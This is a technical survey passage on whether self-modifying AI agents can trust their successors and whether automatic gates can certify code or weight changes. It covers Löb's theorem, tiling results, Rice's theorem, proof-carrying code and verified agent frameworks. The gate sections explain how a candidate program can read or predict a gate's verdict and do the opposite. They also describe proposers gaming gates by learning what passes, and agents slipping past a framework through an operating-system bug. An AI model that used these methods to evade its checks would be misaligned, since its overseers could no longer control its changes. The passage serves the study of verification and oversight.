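If the system gives a sentence a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it is certain that it does so. An exact version of this principle would lead to a contradiction. This version avoids the contradiction but still leaves the system wrong about a sentence G that states "P(G) is less than 1", where P(G) is the probability the system gives G. If P(G) were less than 1, the system would be certain of that and therefore of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. So P(G) is 1 and G is false, yet the system is certain of G. It is also certain that P(G) is above 0.99, above 0.999 and above every other fraction less than 1, so it underestimates P(G) by less than any positive fraction.

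This is a lot of self-knowledge for a consistent system, but the proof shows only that a suitable P exists, and no program can compute one. As the previous section mentioned, an agent built on this approach also fails a version of the button paradox. Tiny errors in a system's beliefs about itself can add up when each successor in an infinite line relies on the next.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable, although extremely slow. It works like a betting market. Each day the system sets prices between 0 and 1 on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as its probabilities. The traders are efficient programs that look for patterns in the prices. The system sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum, and many good properties follow from this condition.

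Self-trust is among them. Write Pₙ for the probabilities on day n, and Eₙ for the expectations they give. Let m be a later day, and let H be 1 if Pₘ(φ) is above p and 0 otherwise. (The exact theorem makes H change smoothly near p, to avoid sentences like G.) If φ counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, then

Eₙ[φ × H] ≳ p × Eₙ[H]

The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. If the system supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95 per cent, it should already give φ at least about 95 per cent on that supposition. It can therefore trust a better-informed later self without knowing what that self will have learned.

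The theorem only describes what happens "as n grows". It guarantees, for example, that after some day the shortfall never exceeds 0.01, but it doesn't specify the day. The system could distrust its later self completely for the first billion days without violating the theorem. The theorem therefore gives no bound to a coding agent that has to decide on day 400 whether to adopt an edit. The later self in the theorem is also the same algorithm after more computation, whereas a successor may run a different algorithm.

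Attempts to move from trusting beliefs to trusting actions have had limited success. One result shows that an agent using logical induction eventually stops preferring another program's choices to its own. The result holds only for a constant number of steps, and only for rival programs whose choices the agent can work out in advance, which excludes any rival as capable as the agent. The agent also learns little about options it never tries, which usually include rewriting its own code.

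### Giving up introspection

Philosophers and computer scientists use logics to model what agents know and believe. Ahrenbach (2024) argues in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the most popular of these logics break down for agents that can consider sentences about themselves. These logics include positive introspection, the rule that an agent which believes something also believes that it believes it. This rule is another form of the third Löb condition. Together with self-referential sentences, it yields Löb's theorem, and an agent that is also supposed to have consistent beliefs ends up believing a contradiction.

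Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection, the rule that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. In the stronger logic, an agent who believes something can't also believe that it doesn't know it. Such an agent is modest about its beliefs, and Löb's theorem no longer follows. But an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a proof system can't be modest in this way, because it can check any proof it finds and so prove that the proof exists.

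A worse problem is that both logics keep the rules that whatever an agent knows is true and that it knows every theorem. These rules lead to a contradiction if we add a sentence g, defined as "the agent does not know g". If the agent knew g, g would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know g. This is what g states, so g is a theorem, and the agent knows it. The contradiction does not depend on introspection. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963. Ahrenbach's logics are consistent without a sentence like g, but they were meant for agents that can form such sentences.

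### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues give up proving that a successor is safe and instead say that an agent trusts its later self if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify that self. A property tiles if agents that have it never want to change it.

Many agents have reasons to change themselves. Suppose that a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that follows a standard decision theory refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this incentive by having the agent choose the action it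 would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything.

One of the two versions, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at once, with a response for every situation that might arise. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it is built. The proof takes only a few lines because any policy that includes self-modifications behaves identically to some policy without them. But a real agent can't plan every response in advance, and UDT 1.1 leaves no later decisions for the agent to trust.

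UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent using it must press a red or green button twice, with no memory of the first press. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent assigns a probability above two thirds to its other press being red, it presses red, and it may end up with $5 instead of $10. The main theorem on UDT 1.0 therefore has to rule out such failures by assumption. It states that, under five assumptions, the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

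| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each change fixes the agent's response to exactly one other situation and cannot force further changes |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A change is worth the same as pretending to make it and then giving the response it would have forced |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the agent knows only that a later response will belong to the best pair of responses, it expects at least as much as if it knew which response that was |
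| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though not of what it will do |

Suppose a change would force the coding agent to run a backup whenever a disk is nearly full. By fairness, the change is worth as much as leaving the code alone and running the backup anyway, which is worth no more than the best possible pair of responses, one now and one when the disk fills up. By the third assumption, the agent expects to do at least that well if its later response comes from the best pair, whatever it is. The last two assumptions let it replace "the response from the best pair" with "whatever I will choose", so it expects to do at least as well by leaving its code alone as by making the change.

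This argument almost respects the restriction that an agent can't foresee a cleverer successor's decisions. Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also regard the limit to one response as severe. An ordinary edit to a harness, such as passing on the last 200 lines of output instead of the first 200, affects the agent's behavior in many situations.

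Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem does not guarantee safety. It relies on the agent's own expectations, so an agent with mistaken beliefs may be content with a disastrous design. "No strict preference" allows indifference, so the agent might still make a change that it considers harmless. The theorem also applies to any goals, so an agent that doesn't care about the customer's data will be just as reluctant to start caring. Tiling offers designers persistence, which is valuable if they got the agent right the first time.

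Logical induction fits UDT badly, although it seems the natural way to replace the unrealistic assumptions about self-knowledge. UDT relies on what the agent believed before it learned anything, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues list extra conditions that they conjecture would help, but they have not yet proved that they do.

A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε and shows that its preference for a self-modification then can't exceed ε either. Other errors in its self-knowledge add to this bound. If the agent repeatedly faces similar decisions, its average error tends to zero, but it could still keep making serious errors indefinitely. For example, an agent that made a serious error in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square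 number would have made a thousand of them after a million rounds, and its average error would still tend to zero. The manuscript also keeps the limit of one response per change. It needs either further assumptions about how decisions interact or a commitment to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, which is unacceptable if one of those actions is deleting a customer's only database.

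Demski has examined the assumption that self-modifications are a special class of actions that always succeed. *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) traces the new approach to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of an updateless decision theory (UDT) agent might communicate with one another. In the resulting paper, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

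### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Critics have doubted from the start that engineers need any of this. They point out that compilers routinely prove useful facts about programs, even though no algorithm can decide every question about them. A type checker, for example, guarantees that a variable meant for numbers never holds text by rejecting any program it can't be sure about, including some that are safe. A self-modifying AI that attached a safety proof to every change, as Amin proposes, would likewise miss some safe changes, but that seems a minor drawback.

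Defenders reply that research on the obstacle began with this point. Their complaint is that an AI can't approve a successor based on the successor's reasoning, which is the main thing a more intelligent successor offers. They never minded that a few safe changes lack proofs.

Both sides are right, but about different properties. The obstacle affects properties that the successor has to judge for itself, such as whether an action will cause serious harm years later, but not those that a program can check, which are the ones engineers now ask of a coding agent. Even without Löb's theorem, nobody could yet prove the properties that the successor has to judge, because nobody has the definition or the model of the world that a proof would need. For now, then, the obstacle is seldom the first problem anyone runs into.

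A second criticism is that designers can avoid the problem of self-trust by fixing one level of the system, such as the learning algorithm or the gate, without limiting how capable everything below it becomes. As the example of the fixed gate showed, this is logically correct, and it is the least demanding solution proposed. The replies concern how the system below the fixed level will behave. Demski and colleagues want safeguards that the AI has no motive to remove, even where designers believe they have ruled out self-modification, because the AI might get around that restriction by influencing people. A learned system may also contain processes that nobody designed, with their own tendencies to preserve or change themselves, and a theorem about the fixed level doesn't cover these.

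The replies show that a fixed level needs protection, but not that tiling theorems can provide it. A theorem about an agent that maximises expected utility and knows its own decision rule has little bearing on a language model, which was trained to predict text and then to complete tasks.

Some critics would do without proofs, arguing that a careful person could probably improve their own mind step by step using ordinary judgement. Defenders of proof reply that small risks add up over many changes. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals, a billion changes will corrupt them about a thousand times. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the average risk per change would have to be about one in a hundred billion, far lower than ordinary judgement can achieve. Formal proof could in principle achieve this, but only for the step from axioms to conclusion.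 If each new version also brings a one-in-a-million chance that the axioms no longer describe the system or its surroundings, a billion changes will still produce about a thousand failures.

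## Can any automatic check tell good changes from bad ones?

A fixed gate avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it must still evaluate candidate programs. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can reliably determine what every other program does.

### Rice's theorem

Rice built on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will halt or run forever on that input. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that uses it to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite.

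Rice's theorem extends this to every property that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For any such property, no checking program that always halts can give the right answer about every program.

No automatic check can always tell whether a tool will ever delete a customer's database. For any program X, someone could write a tool that runs X in isolation and deletes the database only if X halts. A check that was always right about such tools could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. But a check can always tell whether an edit is shorter than 200 lines, because that depends only on the edit's text.

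Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that it is harder to confirm that a program is safe than that it is unsafe. If a tool ever deletes the database, someone who runs it for long enough will see it happen, but no amount of watching can show that it never will. In Pérez-Acle's example, a short program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Mathematicians had found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a test run would reveal nothing for a very long time.

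For some requirements, watching a program run can't always show whether it complies. One example is "every request eventually gets an answer". An unanswered request may still get its answer in the next minute, and a thousand answered requests don't show that the next one will be answered. Compliance is easier to confirm when the requirement is to do something visible. If the agent must make a backup before it changes anything on a given job, an observer only has to wait for the backup.

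### A candidate that does the opposite

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and colleagues take any gate V that always halts with a verdict and construct a candidate program q that V misjudges. A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when started on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The incumbent p outputs 0, so a candidate is an improvement exactly when it scores 1. The candidate q runs V on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects.

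| Verdict of V on q | Output of q | Is q better than p? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | No | V accepted a change that is no improvement, so it is not sound |
| Reject | 1 | Yes | V rejected an improvement, so it is not complete |

V has to give one verdict or the other. So no gate that always halts is both sound and complete for improvement.

The argument needs a program that can hand its own text to the gate. It can't simply contain a quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to contain another quotation, and so on. Kleene's recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, shows that such programs exist anyway. Let f be any computable rule that turns one program text into another. The theorem says that some program e behaves exactly like f(e). The proof takes three steps:

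1. For any program u, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own text, treats the output as a program, and runs that. (A computer can write d(u) by copying u into a template.)
2. Let v be the program that turns any text u into f(d(u)).
3. Then d(v) runs v on v's own text, obtains f(d(v)) and runs it. So d(v) is the required program e.

To get q, let f(e) be the program that runs V on (p, e), then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares this kind of construction to a quine, a program that prints its own source code. A quine contains a template of itself and an instruction to insert the template into itself.

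Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect gate, since "better than p" is a property of a program's behaviour. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that uses the gate's own verdict to make that verdict wrong. The proof works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as one program can score better than another. They also wrote this theorem and their next two in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

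The argument depends on the gate always halting. If V ran forever on q, then q would also run forever and score 0, so V would have made no error. For this incumbent, a gate could run each candidate and accept it once it outputs 1. That gate would accept every improvement and nothing else, but it would run forever on many of the other candidates.

### Searching, flipping coins and keeping secrets

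Developers might be content with one good change instead of a verdict on every candidate. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher that reads the proposer's code and must return an improvement whenever the proposer's list contains one. They construct a list with a new candidate at the top and copies of the incumbent below it. The new candidate outputs 0 if the searcher returns it, which makes it no improvement, and 1 otherwise, which makes it the only improvement on the list. The searcher therefore either returns a program that is no improvement or returns nothing and misses the one that is.

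Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and, for any candidate, gives the wrong verdict with probability at most one third. A program without coins could run this gate on every possible sequence of flips and adopt the majority verdict. With ten flips there are 1,024 sequences, and the program accepts if the gate accepts on 700 of them. The majority is always right, so the program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist.

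This is consistent with the hypothesis test described earlier, which measures performance only on a sample of tasks and provides no comparable guarantee about rejections.

Developers could also hide the gate's code from the proposer. This may stop the proposer from constructing q, but q still exists, so the gate still isn't right about every candidate. A gate that remembers earlier candidates fails in the same way, with a different q for each state of its memory. The theorems assume that the gate is a computer program, so they don't cover a gate that consults a person, but this doesn't show that people judge candidates any better.

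### What a time limit restores

Designers can recover the guarantees if they accept a bounded score, which counts only what a program achieves within a fixed number of steps T, and limit both the number of proposals and the time for producing each one. The gate can then run each candidate for up to T steps and return the first that beats the incumbent. This check is sound, and it finds an improvement whenever the list contains one, as measured by the bounded score. Testing 50 proposals for up to an hour each takes at most about two days.

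Here, the candidate that does the opposite of the verdict scores 0 because it runs out of time. To learn the verdict, it would have to run a search that uses up to T steps on each candidate, and it cannot finish that search within T steps.

A gate can often save time by reading a program's code instead of running it, but not always. Pérez-Acle proves that a gate that is right about every program must spend roughly the whole time limit on some of them. If it answered much sooner, a program could get the gate's answer and still have time to do the opposite. Pérez-Acle tried eight gates with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, each against a program written to defeat it. Only the gate that ran the program for the full limit was ever right.

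For the same reason, the finite memory of real computers helps little. A program with 100 bits of memory, enough for about a dozen characters of text, can be in 2¹⁰⁰ states. Going through them all would take a very fast computer tens of thousands of years, like the Gödel machine's proof search in the earlier example.

### How accepted changes can make a system worse

A bounded score may also reward the wrong changes. Moser and colleagues prove this with a series of programs, which one can picture as versions of the coding agent. The agent has ten jobs, and the gate stops each test after an hour. The first version does every job correctly but takes slightly over an hour on each. Every edit makes one job fast and breaks another.

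| Version | Correct within an hour | Correct but slower | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate's comparisons are correct, since each version does beat the last on the bounded score, but the agent ends up doing half as much of its work correctly. This can happen even if no candidate has any information about the gate. A stricter rule that rejects any edit that fails a job the incumbent passed would not help, because the jobs the edits ruin had already failed their tests by timing out.

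The damage is limited because any job the agent does correctly within an hour also counts towards the true score, so the true score never falls below the bounded one. If an agent passes 95 of 100 jobs within the hour, the next accepted edit leaves it with at least 96 correct. So the example is most worrying for systems that do much valuable work that the tests can't measure. The guarantee also covers only the jobs in the test, and the agent may get worse at others.

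Moser and colleagues recommend a short time limit for routine checks and a longer one for occasional checks. In the example, a two-hour limit would reveal the loss immediately. They do not establish how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer checks.

### Must a certified system stop changing?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026, since retitled) reaches a much broader conclusion. It argues that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever", because a system must stop changing its behaviour before any algorithm can certify that it will stay safe.

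The first half of the paper concerns systems that don't change. It applies Rice's theorem to programs with unlimited inputs. For finite machines, it uses a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which shows that no program can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. These results rule out a universal verifier, but not a proof about one particular system. The paper acknowledges that exhaustive search can check a fixed finite structure.

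The second half considers an update rule that turns every program into a successor. Its central theorem makes three assumptions: a program that never answers is unsafe and stays unsafe after the update, the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and the rule's effect depends only on a program's behaviour. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update changes its safety status.

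This theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer only the input 0. Every updated program is therefore unsafe, so if we know the original program is safe, we can predict that the update will make it unsafe. No algorithm can decide for every original program whether it is safe, but that already follows from Rice's theorem.

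A system does not have to stop changing to stay safe, either. For example, a rule could make each successor first run the old program on the input 0. If the result is 0, the successor runs forever. Otherwise, it adds 1 to the old program's answer for each input. This rule turns a safe program that always answers 0 into an unsafe one, so it meets the theorem's assumptions. But if the first program answers each number n with n + 1, its successor answers n + 2, the next answers n + 3, and so on. The program changes with every update, and a short proof shows that it will always answer.

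Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervising one AI with another leads to an endless regress, because an adequate supervisor must be as general as the AI it supervises and must modify itself as well. A proof checker does not have to be that general or modify itself. It is a short, fixed program that can check a proof about a far more capable system if something else finds the proof.

Another of the paper's theorems, more relevant to current practice, applies to checkers that only observe behaviour on a finite set of inputs chosen in advance. Infinitely many systems behave well on those inputs and badly on all others, and such a checker approves every one. This is a good reason not to let a proposer learn the test data. The theorem doesn't cover checkers that read code or proofs, or those that draw their tests at random from the agent's real work. Random tests of this kind would soon detect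 a system that fails at nearly all of that work.

The paper acknowledges that its theorem about updates may not apply if designers permit only a small, fixed set of changes, though this would limit the system's ability to improve itself. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses similar theorems to argue that general guarantees are unattainable, but it also accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify.

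### Gates that reject too much

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves that no procedure can always give a correct verdict on the unlimited future of every system. It also lists the cases its theorem leaves open: checkers that may abstain, restricted classes of systems, controllers that change what the system does next, and fixed time horizons.

The first two allow a sound gate that accepts only what it can recognise as safe. Pérez-Acle gives the exact condition for such a gate to be useful. Designers first decide which changes the gate must accept. A sound gate that always answers and accepts all of these changes exists if and only if they belong to some set that contains no forbidden change and has a reliable test for membership. For example, designers may want to let the coding agent choose how many lines of test output it reads, from 1 to 10,000. If every value in this range is safe,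 the gate only has to check that an edit changes nothing but this number and keeps it within the range. It will reject every other edit, including many good ones.

A gate that requires a checkable proof with each change can accept a much wider range of changes. It always halts, and it is sound if its axioms are true. Moser and colleagues show that it still misses infinitely many improvements, because a computer could list every change that has a proof by going through all possible proofs, but no computer can list every true improvement. An incumbent may score 0 only because it runs forever, which no finite observation can confirm. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity, and argues for moving towards proof-based verification for this reason.

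For any sound gate with n bits of code, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about n bits that the gate can't certify. The program searches for a certificate from the gate that the program is safe, and misbehaves if it finds one. A sound gate never issues this certificate, so the program never misbehaves.

People who trust the gate can follow this argument and see that the program is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) make this gap the main result of *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They show that even a checker that may answer "don't know" must fail on some program that people can easily prove to be well behaved by assuming that the checker is never wrong. As with Löb's theorem, the checker can't use this assumption about itself.

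Nobody needs a program whose only purpose is to contradict a gate, so nothing useful is lost by rejecting it. Pérez-Acle's experiments suggest that ordinary programs are much easier to check. Sound methods could determine whether a program was safe for 98.2 per cent of the 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a toy language. Of 2.2 million longer random programs, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test that ran for only 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs at the greatest length, 24 instructions, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

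These rates don't carry over to a self-improving agent, whose proposals are not random. It chooses them to pass the gate.

### How close do real proposers come?

A candidate can defeat a gate in the way the proof describes only if it has the gate's code or an accurate prediction of the gate's verdict, has enough time to use it, and behaves differently depending on the result. An agent that edits its own harness could meet the first condition if it can read the gate. Zhang and colleagues note that Kleene's theorem applies directly to the code around a language model. They find no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights, so the proof's construction applies less directly to a model that rewrites its weights.

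An agent that can't read the gate may still learn to predict it. According to Moser and colleagues, it can ask the reviewer in advance, learn from earlier verdicts, or read the reviewer's comments. The proof requires certainty about one particular verdict, so predictions that are right nine times in ten wouldn't reproduce it, but they would be enough to mislead the gate often. Most automated research loops also have time limits, which make the full construction even harder.

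An ordinary improvement loop also rewards only accepted candidates, because nobody uses a rejected one, however good it is. A proposer that learns what the gate accepts will therefore tend towards candidates that pass, whether or not they are better. It can do this without self-reference or a copy of the gate. Moser and colleagues describe this kind of gaming as already routine. Designers could prevent a proposer from learning about the gate by withholding all feedback, but then the agent couldn't learn from the gate's verdicts which changes had worked.

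## What can be proved about the AI systems that exist today?

A sound proof checker never accepts a false statement, however well the system proposing a change knows the checker. Tests don't provide this guarantee, because the system can game them. Engineers can already use proof checkers to control changes to an agent's ordinary code, but they can prove far less about changes to its weights.

### Code that comes with a proof

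*Proof-Carrying Code* (George Necula, 1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from an untrusted source. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy stating what a program may do and under what conditions. Whoever supplies a program attaches a proof that it follows the policy. The computer checks the proof once and can then run the program without supervision.

The computer goes through the program instruction by instruction and derives a formula, the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the program follows the policy. The supplier must attach a proof of exactly this formula. An instruction that reads memory, for example, adds the requirement that the program may read that address. For a loop, the supplier also has to state an invariant, a condition that is true at the start of each pass. If someone alters the program, the formula usually changes and the old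 proof fails, but if the proof still passes, the altered program also follows the policy.

The coding agent's edited tool passes on the last 200 lines of a log. If the log has n lines, numbered from 0 to n − 1, the tool reads lines n − 200 to n − 1. The verification condition requires every line number the tool reads to be at least 0, whatever n is. With 150 lines, the tool would start at line −50, so the condition is false and can't be proved. A test that used only long logs would miss this error. If the agent makes the tool start at 0 or n − 200, whichever is larger, the condition is easy to prove.

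Checking a proof is quick, even when finding it is hard. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tested the method on packet filters, small programs that choose which network traffic to pass on. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, after which the filter ran at full speed. Lee (1996) reported that finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no help from a programmer. This suits a self-modifying agent, because the agent can search for the proofs itself, and the protected layer needs only a policy and a small, fixed checker.

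The difficulty of a proof also depends on the property being proved. According to *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, languages such as Rust check memory safety almost automatically, with some hints from the programmer. Proving that a program computes exactly the right result usually takes much more work, and proving that its running time doesn't reveal secrets is a separate task.

### Limits that hold whatever the model does

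Proof-carrying code can cover the tools that an agent writes, but a language model decides how to use them. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verify the agent framework rather than the model. The framework is the software that turns the model's output into actions such as writing a file or making a payment. Their proof replaces the model with an empty procedure that may return any action. The proof must therefore show that the framework obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.

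Suppose the policy limits the agent's spending to $100. The framework records the total s spent so far, and makes a payment of x only if s + x ≤ 100. At the start, s is 0. If s is at most 100 before an action, it is at most 100 afterwards, because the framework either leaves s unchanged or raises it to s + x after checking that s + x ≤ 100. By induction, the agent never spends more than $100, whatever the model outputs. Similar arguments work for limits on deletions and network access.

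If a proof about an agent framework assumes nothing about the model, it still holds after the agent rewrites its prompts or receives new weights. Engineers have to redo it only when the framework changes. Moon and Varshney completed such a proof for PocketFlow, a small agent framework, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

They assume that every effect on the outside world passes through the framework. An agent that exploited a bug in the operating system could get around the framework, and they mention a Linux flaw that existed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed. The policy can refer only to things the framework records, such as amounts and file names. It can block a payment that breaks the limit, but not a $50 payment to a fraudster whom nobody has listed. It also cannot ensure that what the agent tells its user is true.

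*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu et al., 2026) verifies agents that keep changing. A planning model writes the agent's program in a language such as Dafny and gives every language model call a contract that its output must meet, for example that a proposed booking change follows the airline's rules. When the program runs, it checks each output against the contract and requests another if the check fails. If retries keep failing, it uses a fallback that provably meets the contract. Dafny can therefore verify the program for all inputs and all weights, so further training can't weaken the guarantee.

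On four tasks, the resulting agents never broke a constraint, and the constraints didn't seem to hurt their performance. On a benchmark that requires adding annotations to programs so that Dafny can verify them, they succeeded 97.0 per cent of the time, compared with 86.9 per cent for the best competing system. Banerjee and colleagues think the constraints helped by ruling out bad candidates early. In airline customer service, however, their agent completed only 52.6 per cent of the tasks, although it broke no rules. The guarantee also depends on checkers that people write and that the proof assumes are correct. If a checker misstates the refund rules, the proof guarantees only that the agent will follow the misstated rules.

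### A compiler that compiles itself

One simple kind of recursive self-improvement already has a complete proof. A compiler translates the programs people write into instructions a processor can run. Suppose engineers prove that a compiler C preserves the behaviour of every program it translates. C is itself a program, so it can translate its own source code. By the theorem, the resulting compiler C₁ behaves as C does, so C₁ is also correct, and so is the compiler that C₁ produces, and so on. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* proposes this as a model problem for AI safety and names CakeML as probably the best-known compiler with verified self-compilation.

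The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because the theorem concerns only what C's code does. But the improvement soon stops. If C always translates a program in the same way, C₁ produces the same translations as C, only faster, so compiling the source again gives another copy of C₁. To improve the compiler further, engineers would have to add new optimisations and prove them correct, or the compiler would have to search for better translations within a time limit, so that a faster version could search further. The post recommends building a verified compiler that searches on a large scale, which existing verified compilers don't do.

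The theorem also covers only the behaviour stated in it. A program usually has many correct translations, so a compiler that serves several customers could leak information about one customer's secret code by letting that code determine which correct translation another customer receives. The post suggests that designers write a set of acceptable rules for choosing between translations, none of which depends on secrets, and let the system pick one rule and keep to it.

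### Proofs about trained networks

An artificial neural network is also a program, made of weighted sums and simple functions such as max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0. Neural-network verification usually means checking whether the output stays acceptable for every input close to a given one, for example whether a network still recognises a stop sign after any small change to the pixels.

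We can prove that a tiny network with output max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x) stays below 0.15 when x is between 0.4 and 0.6. Each term is at most 0.1, but this only shows that the output is at most 0.2. We can get a tighter bound by splitting the range of x at 0.5. The second term is 0 when x is 0.5 or more, and the first term is 0 when x is 0.5 or less, so the output is at most 0.1.

Tools such as CROWN calculate bounds, as in the first step. This is fast, but the bounds can be too imprecise. Others, such as Reluplex, also split the problem into cases. This gives exact answers, but a network with 300 such terms can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

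For language models, recent methods can bound the probability of bad outputs. Moon and Varshney describe BEAVER, a 2025 tool that calculates guaranteed bounds on how often a model's output satisfies a constraint, such as containing no leaked personal data. It handles constraints that stay broken once an output breaks them, so it doesn't need to explore an output past its first violation. Suppose that for some prompt, outputs with a total probability of 0.2 per cent have broken the constraint, 99.5 per cent have finished without breaking it, and 0.3 per cent remain unexplored. The probability that the model breaks the constraint is then between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. Two tools from 2026, C³LLM and Lumos, rely on sampling instead, so their bounds are statistical.

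These methods need a precise definition of the property to be proved, and nobody has one for deceiving a user or giving harmful advice. They also analyse one set of weights, so every training update requires a new calculation.

### A ball of safe weights

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes a gate that covers many updates with one proof, as a way around a limit on gates that classify changes statistically. The gate needs an incumbent that has passed a full safety check with room to spare. For a robot, the safety margin m is the smallest distance between its path and any obstacle, over a fixed list of routes. The Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly behaviour can change with the parameters: if the parameters move a distance D, no point on the robot's path moves by more than L × D. Let θ₀ be the incumbent's parameters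 and θ the candidate's. The gate accepts the candidate if

‖θ − θ₀‖ < r, where r = m / L

The left-hand side is the straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters. If it is less than r = m/L, the path moves by less than L × r = m, so the robot can't reach an obstacle. Every candidate inside this ball is safe, so the gate only has to calculate this distance.

In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tried this on a simulated robot with 240 parameters. With m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, the radius was 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, none of them unsafe, and took 0.01 milliseconds for each, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full check. But Scrivens had made the changes small enough to fit within the radius, typically changing each parameter by 0.00033. If each parameter had typically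 changed by 0.01, as in earlier experiments, a typical proposed change would have been about 21 times the radius, and the gate would have accepted fewer than one in a million.

A system can change its parameters further by moving from one ball to another. When its parameters reach the edge of a ball, the system runs the full safety check on them and, if they pass, makes them the centre of the next ball. Scrivens tested single balls and chains of balls on several systems.

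| System | Trainable parameters | Source of L | Meaning of "safe" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 84 to 17,408 | Derived | No collision on a fixed list of routes | Every sampled change inside the ball was safe |
| Simulated robot arm with obstacles | 496 | Estimated | The arm avoids the obstacles | One run in five had 6 false acceptances in 400 checks |
| GPT-2, a small language model | 147,456 | Estimated | Prediction error on new text stays below a threshold | All 50 sampled changes inside the ball were safe |
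| Qwen2.5-7B, a larger language model | 1,261,568 | Estimated | The model passes 10 test prompts | The ball accepted 158 of 200 updates, and the model passed all 42 full checks |

Scrivens calls the guarantee unconditional for the networks of up to 17,408 parameters, because L was derived mathematically. The guarantee still applies only to the listed routes in a simulated world. For the largest of these networks, the derived L is 6,533 and the estimated L is 8.5, so the proven ball has a radius almost 770 times smaller than the estimate would give.

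For GPT-2, "safe" meant that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after fine-tuning. A model can meet this condition and still give dangerous advice. Scrivens changed the parameters in 100 random directions, estimated L from the results, and multiplied that estimate by five to get 0.168. With a margin of 16.31, the formula then gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, so the experiment never tested the full ball. Eight of 100 changes outside the smaller ball were unsafe. If any of them lay within 97 of the centre, the estimate of L was too low.

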